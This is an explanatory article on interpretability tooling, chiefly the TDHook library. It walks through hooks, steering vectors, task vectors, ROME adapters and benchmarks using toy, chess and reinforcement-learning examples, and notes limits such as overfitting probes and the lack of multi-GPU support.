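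Training-data attribution traces a model's behaviour to examples in its training data. Influence functions, for instance, estimate how the trained model would differ if one example had counted slightly more during training. TracIn estimates how training steps on one example changed the model's loss on another by adding up the estimated effects over saved versions of the model.

The two-unit network can show the idea behind TracIn, using the output instead of the loss. Suppose we train only the output weights, (1, 2), using half the squared error and a step size of 0.01. One training example is input B with a target of 5, and another is the input (2, 1) with a target of 6. The network outputs 4 and 5, so both outputs are too low by 1.

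| Training example | Hidden activations | Change to the output weights | Change in the output on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (4, 0) | (0.04, 0) | 0.16 |
| (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (0.03, 0.01) | 0.14 |

B therefore gets a slightly higher score for its influence on the output for A, even though it does not activate h2.

The result is a set of scores, as in attribution, but the scores belong to training examples instead of parts of the input or the network. The calculation uses gradients with respect to the weights, but it doesn't describe a structure in the weights or edit the final model. Other methods for the same purpose use different data. Representer point selection compares the last-layer activations of training examples with those of the input. OLMoTrace searches the training text for passages that match the model's output word for word, without looking inside the model.

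Poupart's three families all take the trained network as given and study how it turns inputs into outputs. Training-data attribution studies how the network got its weights, so a full test of its scores would require training another model on different data. *Towards Unified Attribution* treats training data separately, which avoids the problem.

Søgaard's two dimensions don't clearly classify methods that explain a model through training instances. Søgaard writes that these methods are "necessarily local", but lists TracIn and representer point selection as global and influence functions as local.

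Barez and colleagues conclude that training-data attribution meets neither of their conditions for mechanistic analysis. They include it in their survey because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic analysis. These researchers study a model's internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then search the training data to check it.

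## How one software library can host all three families

Attribution, latent manipulation and weight-based methods need software that can read or replace activations in the forward pass, read or replace gradients in the backward pass, and temporarily load different weights. PyTorch, a framework for building and training neural networks, provides all three operations. Poupart's library TDHook builds on them, adding a shared data format and a way to undo each change.

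### Hooks and temporary weights

A hook is a function attached to a layer that runs when the layer does. TDHook uses four main kinds.

| Hook | When it runs | What it can read or replace |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pre-hook | Before the layer computes | The layer's input |
| Forward hook | After the layer computes | The layer's output |
| Backward pre-hook | Before the backward pass goes through the layer | The gradient with respect to the layer's output |
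| Backward hook | After the backward pass goes through the layer | The gradient with respect to the layer's input |

In PyTorch, the two-unit network would be a linear layer, a ReLU layer and another linear layer. On input B, a forward pre-hook on the ReLU layer receives the layer's input, (4, −2), and a forward hook receives its output, (4, 0). The choice of hook matters for attribution patching, whose estimates were exact after the ReLU but wrong before it.

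Replacing a gradient does not affect the forward pass. On input A, the gradient at the ReLU layer's output is (1, 2). If a backward pre-hook changes this to (1, 0), the network still outputs 8, but the gradient with respect to the inputs changes from (3, −1) to (1, 1). The new value is the part of the original gradient that passes through h1. A library can implement guided backpropagation the same way, with a hook at every ReLU.

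Changing the weights doesn't require a hook. PyTorch can load stored weights into a model, and a program can restore the originals after the run.

Hooks work only at the boundaries between layers, so they can't reach values computed partway through a layer's code unless a developer has made that step a separate layer. TransformerLens, a library for studying transformer language models, deals with this by providing named hook points inside the attention layers. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* includes an example that switches off one attention head by setting part of a named activation to zero. To do this in an ordinary PyTorch model, a researcher first has to find where the head's output passes from one layer to another, such as the input to the attention layer's output matrix.

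### A wrapped model with named data

TDHook stores its data in a TensorDict, a collection of named arrays of numbers that can also contain other collections. PyTorch's *What is TensorDict?* gives the example of four robots, with their joint positions in one entry and the colour and depth images from their cameras in a nested collection. Selecting the first two robots retrieves their data from every entry at once.

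This format suits interpretability because most of its data comes in named groups. Activations belong to layers, gradients belong to inputs or layers, and weights belong to parameters. Attribution patching, for instance, needs the activations from two runs and the gradients from one. If all three collections use the same layer names, one line of code can subtract and multiply them for every layer. For the ReLU layer, with B as the source and A as the destination, the calculation is

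[(4, 0) − (4, 2)] · (1, 2) = (0, −4)

with the multiplication done separately for each unit.

A second component, the TensorDictModule, wraps a model or function so that it reads certain named entries and writes its results under other names, according to PyTorch's documentation. The rest of the program can then call a model with three inputs and two outputs the same way it calls a model with one of each.

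TDHook adds its own wrapper, called HookedModel in the paper and HookedModule in the code. To use a method, a researcher calls its `prepare` function on the model. The function returns a context that installs the method's hooks when a block of code begins and removes them when the block ends. According to the July 2026 documentation, TDHook also cleans up if the setup fails partway through.

Forgotten hooks cause errors. If a hook that sets h2 to zero stays in place after an experiment, every later run on A will give 4 instead of 8, with nothing to show why. A note in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module* recommends resetting hooks often. It adds that the main problems come from hooks on gradients, because they have to stay in place until the backward pass has finished. TDHook's contexts reduce this risk but don't remove it, because a researcher can also get the hooked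 model directly from `prepare`, without a block of code whose end triggers the clean-up.

### Get and set calls

For experiments that have no ready-made method, TDHook lets researchers read and replace values themselves. A get call asks for a layer's activation, and a set call replaces it. In version 0.1.2 of TDHook, patching h2 from B into A would work as follows:

1. Open a run on input B and make a get call for the output of the ReLU layer. The model has not run yet, so the call returns a placeholder.
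2. Close the run. TDHook now runs the model, stores (4, 0) where the placeholder points, and removes the hook.
3. Open a run on input A and make a set call for the same layer, using the placeholder as the new value.
4. Close the run. The ReLU layer's output changes from (4, 2) to (4, 0), and the network outputs 4.

This replaces the whole layer, which works here because h1 is 4 on both inputs. To change only part of a layer, the researcher supplies a function that takes the original output and returns an edited version.

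The delay can be confusing, because code inside the block that tries to use an activation runs before the activation exists. But it lets the researcher define several changes and then apply them all in one forward pass. The library also has versions of the calls for gradients, and a stop call that ends the run at a chosen layer, so a researcher probing layer 5 of a 40-layer model doesn't have to run the remaining 35 layers.

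TDHook checks for some common mistakes. PyTorch models often keep their layers in a list that never runs as a layer itself, so a hook on the list would do nothing. TDHook warns users who try this, and raises an error if a replacement value has a different type from the original. Neither check can detect a hook on the wrong layer.

### Integrated gradients

To calculate integrated gradients for input A with B as the baseline, a researcher stores (3, 1) under "input" and (1, 3) under "baseline, input". They also supply a function that selects which output to explain. TDHook runs the model and computes its gradients along the path between the two inputs, then stores the scores under "attr, input", in the same shape as the input. The result should be close to (4, 0), the exact answer from the earlier calculation.

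The example in TDHook's *Getting Started* uses a baseline of zeros, which would give (9, −1) here. Both calls are valid, and the program cannot determine which baseline suits the researcher's question.

The network in that example is also untrained, so its weights are random, but TDHook still returns a score for each input. That is fine for showing how the code works, but it means that getting scores is no evidence that a model has learned anything.

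### Steering vectors

The June 2026 code splits steering into two steps. First, TDHook runs the model on two sets of examples, labelled "positive" and "negative", and records the activations at the chosen layers. It subtracts each negative example's activations from those of the matching positive example and averages the differences. Then a separate method changes a layer's output while the model runs. The researcher supplies a function that takes the output and returns a new one, and a forward hook substitutes the new output.

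The first step gives the same misleading direction as before, (2, 0), when applied to the four earlier examples for the concept "x2 is 1". Adding this direction on input A raises the output from 8 to 10, although raising x2 would lower the output.

The researcher's function can return anything, so the same hook can also project out a direction, set a feature to a fixed strength, or vary the strength from token to token.

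The June code has a bug that affects steering at several layers. The function receives the current layer's name so that it can choose the right vector, but each hook looks up this name only when it runs. By then, the loop that created the hooks has finished, so the name is always that of the last layer. A function that chooses vectors by name would therefore add the last layer's vector at every steered layer. Version 0.3.0 may have fixed this. Creating a separate steering object for each layer avoids the bug either way.

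### Task vectors

TDHook does task vector arithmetic without hooks. It puts all of a model's parameters in one TensorDict and those of a fine-tuned copy in another, then subtracts the first from the second. It can then scale the difference, add it to the original weights and load the result into the model for the duration of a block of code.

Suppose fine-tuning changed only the output weight on h2, from 2 to 3. The task vector is then 1 for this weight and 0 for the other five. At a strength of 1, the network outputs 10 on A and 4 on B. At −1, it outputs 6 on A and still 4 on B. When the block ends, the network returns to its original weights.

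TDHook can also choose the strength. The researcher supplies a list of values to try, a function that measures performance on the task, and another that checks whether the model is still good enough at other things. TDHook tests every value, discards those that fail the check, and picks the one with the highest task score.

When the goal is to make a model forget a task, the researcher has to supply a first function whose score rises as accuracy on that task falls. If the function measures ordinary accuracy instead, TDHook will choose the strength at which the model forgets least.

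Swapping all the weights also takes much more memory than steering. In a model with 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the original weights, the task vector and the combined weights take 16 GB each. A steering vector for a layer with 4,096 activations takes about 8 kB.

### Adapters that leave the weights alone

TDHook's package for weight-based methods also contains adapters, which cover sparse autoencoders, transcoders and ROME. Each adapter has a function, a layer to read from and a layer to write to. In the June code, the adapters don't change any of the model's parameters.

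For a sparse autoencoder, the adapter reads an activation and replaces it with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so it reads from and writes to the same layer. For a transcoder, it reads the input to an MLP layer and replaces the MLP's output with the transcoder's.

It may seem strange that ROME works this way too, since its purpose is to edit a weight matrix. But ROME adds a rank-one matrix a·bᵀ to the original matrix W, and on any input z to that matrix,

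(W + a·bᵀ)·z = W·z + (b·z)·a

An adapter can read z, calculate the second term and add it to the layer's usual output. In the two-unit network, ROME raised the output weight on h2 from 2 to 3. An adapter that reads h2 and adds it to the final output produces the same outputs, 10 on A and 4 on B, while leaving the stored weight at 2.

This is a practical use of the equivalence between activation changes and weight changes. A temporary edit is convenient for an experiment because nobody has to restore the model afterwards. To share the edited model as an ordinary file, someone would have to write the change into the weight matrix.

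### Combining methods

Many interpretability experiments combine several methods, and TDHook's Workflow interface connects them by name. In TDHook's example, the workflow calculates integrated gradients and passes the scores to a function that sums their absolute values. Before running the model, it checks that each step will have the entries it needs.

For input A with B as the baseline, the total is 4. With a baseline of zeros, the scores are (9, −1). They add up to 8, but the total is 10 because it ignores their signs. The workflow can check that the scores exist before the next step uses them, but the researcher has to decide whether ignoring the signs makes sense.

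Some methods cannot share a single run. According to TDHook's July documentation, methods that run together share one context and one wrapper, so the library rejects any method that needs its own special version of either. It does this before changing the model, rather than running the method incorrectly. In the June code, task vectors and adapters both have special contexts and wrappers, so they would apparently fail this check. A researcher who wanted to steer a model changed by a task vector could instead load the new weights first and then prepare the model for steering.

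The three families can therefore share a library and a data format without being freely combinable.

### A chess network with two outputs

Poupart designed TDHook partly for models that many libraries handle awkwardly, such as those with several outputs. One example is Maia-1900, a neural network trained to play chess like a human. It processes the board through six shared blocks, then outputs both scores for the possible moves and probabilities of winning, drawing and losing.

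Poupart calculated gradient saliency for a position in which Black can force checkmate in two moves. A rook gives check, the white king moves to the side, and the rook, protected by a bishop, then delivers mate. The saliency scores differed between the two outputs.

| Output explained | Positive scores | Negative scores |
|---|---|---|
| The best move | Black's rook and bishop | White's king |
| Black's chance of winning | Black's attacking pieces and White's queen | Black's king and pawn |

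Poupart suggests that White's queen has a positive score because a black knight can capture it, and that Black's king and pawn have negative scores because they are weak points.

These explanations are plausible, but they came after the scores, and someone who knows chess could probably find a reason for many other patterns. Poupart acknowledges that saliency has limited predictive power here. A more direct test would be to remove the bishop and run the network again. Chess suits this test because a board with one piece fewer is usually still an ordinary position, unlike a photograph with a grey square in it.

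### A reinforcement-learning agent with two networks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Poupart used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an agent to balance a double pendulum on a moving cart. The agent had two separate networks, each with six hidden layers of 32 units. The policy network chose actions, and the value network predicted future rewards.

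TorchRL, the reinforcement-learning library that Poupart used, groups both networks inside the object that calculates the training loss. TDHook could wrap that object and train probes on the layers of both networks to predict the agent's action.

As expected, the policy network's layers contained more information about the action than the value network's. But probes on the value network still did better than a probe trained directly on the agent's observations. The value network never receives the action, but it processes the same observations as the policy network, so it may calculate features of the pendulum's position that also predict what the policy will do.

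The results were worse in the last layers. For the policy network, Poupart attributes this to compression and to the randomness of the actions, which the agent draws from a probability distribution. In the value network's last layers, the probes overfitted their training data.

A later notebook, TDHook's *TorchRL PPO Action Probing*, repeats the set-up with an untrained agent and only 100 time steps, 80 for training the probes and 20 for testing them. It measures the probes' accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average, and negative for worse ones. At one layer of the policy network, R² was 0.429 on the training data and −3.136 on the test data.

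The notebook attributes the poor results to the lack of training. That can't be the whole reason, because the probes partly fit their training data. With up to 32 activations and just 80 examples, a linear probe can easily overfit by learning accidental patterns. The result for the first linear layer supports this explanation. That layer only mixes the agent's 11 observations, which gives the probe less to overfit, and the probe's R² was 0.057 in training and 0.160 in testing. The notebook usefully demonstrates how to probe two networks together, but its scores are not evidence about a trained agent.

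### The 2025 benchmark

Poupart compared TDHook with other libraries by using it to reproduce the introductory task from each library's documentation and checking that the results were consistent.

| Library | Task |
|---|---|
| Captum | Integrated gradients |
| zennit | Layer-wise relevance propagation |
| NNsight | An intervention on activations |
| TransformerLens | Storing activations |

Poupart measured time and memory use across more than a hundred variations, with different random seeds, model sizes and batch sizes, and counted preparing the model separately from the calculation. Each variation ran in a separate process on the same hardware, with part of an A100 GPU, seven processor cores and 100 GB of memory.

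TDHook was up to twice as fast as Captum at integrated gradients for several outputs, both with and without a GPU. Poupart attributes this to Captum calculating gradients for one number at a time, while TDHook can handle several together. Someone explaining a single output has no reason to expect the same advantage. Poupart also notes that Captum uses memory efficiently.

TransformerLens converted each model to a standard format, so it needed extra memory during preparation and Poupart couldn't reproduce its task exactly. TransformerLens can now load models differently, using TransformerBridge, so this comparison may no longer hold.

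In a second benchmark, Poupart installed each library separately and measured how much disk space and how many file-system entries it required. TDHook took up about half as much space as TransformerLens. Its only two dependencies are PyTorch, which anyone with a PyTorch model already has, and the TensorDict library. The number of files can matter on shared research computers because some of them limit it. For most other users, the disk space saved is small compared with the size of a language model.

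All these measurements are for version 0.1. According to the release page for version 0.3.0, the current benchmarks are not claimed to reproduce them. The new benchmarks check that TDHook's results agree with those of other libraries before recording time and memory. The twofold speed-up dates from 2025 and may not hold for the current version.

### Version 0.3.0

Poupart released version 0.3.0 in September 2026. It requires Python 3.11 or newer. The installation file is about 111 kB, so the two dependencies take up nearly all the disk space in a new installation.

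Some of the older code has since changed. The June 2026 documentation had no module for workflows. Version 0.1.2 used the run blocks with get and set calls described above to read and change activations step by step, whereas the 0.3.0 tutorials use an interface called HookSession. The principles are the same, but anyone writing new code should check the names and details against the current reference.

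TDHook's *Tutorials* covers methods that were not in the original paper's list, including ways to compare the representations in two models and to estimate how many dimensions a set of activations really uses. It also includes three reproductions of published research:

- The ROME notebook runs causal tracing and temporary rank-one edits, then compares them with the official ROME code on a selection of CounterFact examples chosen in advance.
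- The *Circuit Insights* notebook covers WeightLens and its companion CircuitLens, which finds the components that contribute to a feature. It uses a limited set of features from Gemma 2 2B.
- The Othello notebook repeats probing and intervention experiments on a model trained on moves from the board game.

Comparing TDHook with the original code for *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)* is a good test of the adapter approach, because the original code edits the weight matrix itself. That code supports only GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and needs a GPU. Matching results would show that TDHook performs the same calculation, but would not solve ROME's known problems.

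The WeightLens notebook partly fills a gap in Poupart's original list, which had no method for reading connections directly from the weights.

### How TDHook compares with other libraries

Poupart's paper includes a table in which TDHook is the only library with every listed feature. That result is expected, because Poupart chose the features "to highlight the tdhook library's strengths". One column shows whether a library supports TensorDict, the format TDHook depends on. The table has no columns for the size of the models a library can handle or for tools that display results.

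The table also lists TransformerLens as having no general way to read and set activations, but its hooks can do both for any activation it exposes in the models it supports. Similarly, the table lists pyvene as having no ready-made methods, but common methods can still be straightforward to run with it. For example, Arora (2023), in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, used pyvene's building blocks to reproduce the first tracing example from the ROME paper.

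The next table compares the main options. The entries for zennit, Inseq, pyvene and NNsight come from Poupart's 2025 descriptions, and those libraries may have changed since.

| Library | Models | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | Any PyTorch model | Attribution, with more than 35 methods |
| zennit | Any PyTorch model | Layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Inseq | Models that generate sequences | Attribution for generated text |
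| pyvene | Any PyTorch model | Interventions defined in a configuration |
| NNsight | Any PyTorch model | Custom interventions, including on remotely hosted models |
| nnterp | Transformers, through NNsight | A common set of layer names across models |
| TransformerLens | More than 9,000 open language models | Reading and changing activations at standard points |
| Interpreto | Language models | Attribution and concept-based explanations |
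| CircuitKIT | Language models | Finding and testing circuits |
| TDHook | Any PyTorch model | Combining methods from all three families |

For attribution alone, Captum is usually the better choice. It has more methods and a built-in check for integrated gradients. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* describes this check as an optional result that shows how far the scores are from adding up to the difference between the two outputs. A researcher can calculate this in TDHook with an extra workflow step, but has to know that it is worth doing.

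For language models, a specialised library saves a lot of preparation. TransformerLens supported more than 50 families of model architecture by June 2026, and the same code can often run on several of them. Interpreto's *Integrated Gradients* takes both a model and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so the library can handle the text. With TDHook, the researcher has to find the right layers, know how each layer arranges its output and match the scores to tokens. If a layer returns several arrays at once, as some do, the researcher also has to write a function that picks out the right one.

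CircuitKIT, a toolkit by Seth and colleagues, is even more specialised. In TDHook, a user who wants to find a circuit and measure its faithfulness would have to assemble most of the procedure themselves.

TDHook makes the most sense for models that don't fit these libraries, such as the chess network and the pendulum agent, and for experiments that combine several kinds of method. It is also a reasonable choice for trying out a new method, since a researcher can write one function and let the library manage the hooks.

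### Large models and easy mistakes

TDHook is less useful for the largest models. In 2025, Poupart listed support for several GPUs as future work. TDHook now has a tutorial on DistributedDataParallel, a PyTorch tool that divides a batch of inputs between processors, and TDHook's hooks run separately on each one. But DistributedDataParallel puts a full copy of the model on every processor, so it doesn't help when a model is too large for one processor. NNsight can run experiments on models hosted by a research service, which is often the only practical option for someone without a computing cluster.

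Storing activations is another problem at this scale. Saving the residual stream after all 32 layers of a model for a million tokens takes about 262 GB, if each token has 4,096 two-byte numbers at each layer. Workflows in version 0.3.0 can keep activations on disk instead of in memory, but it is still better to save only the layers an experiment needs.

Ready-made methods also make it easier for people to run an analysis they don't fully understand. Poupart warns that non-experts could over-interpret the results, and that someone could use the tools to bypass a model's safety measures. The second risk exists without TDHook too, because PyTorch's own hooks allow the same changes to a model with a little more work.

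The first risk is harder to avoid because the most serious mistakes in this field produce no error message. A poorly chosen baseline, an unbalanced set of examples or a probe with too little data still gives results in the correct format. Workflows could help if researchers used them to add tests as well as further analysis. For example, after an attribution step, a workflow could remove the highest-scoring feature and measure the change in the output. The researcher could then see whether the feature's score matched that change.
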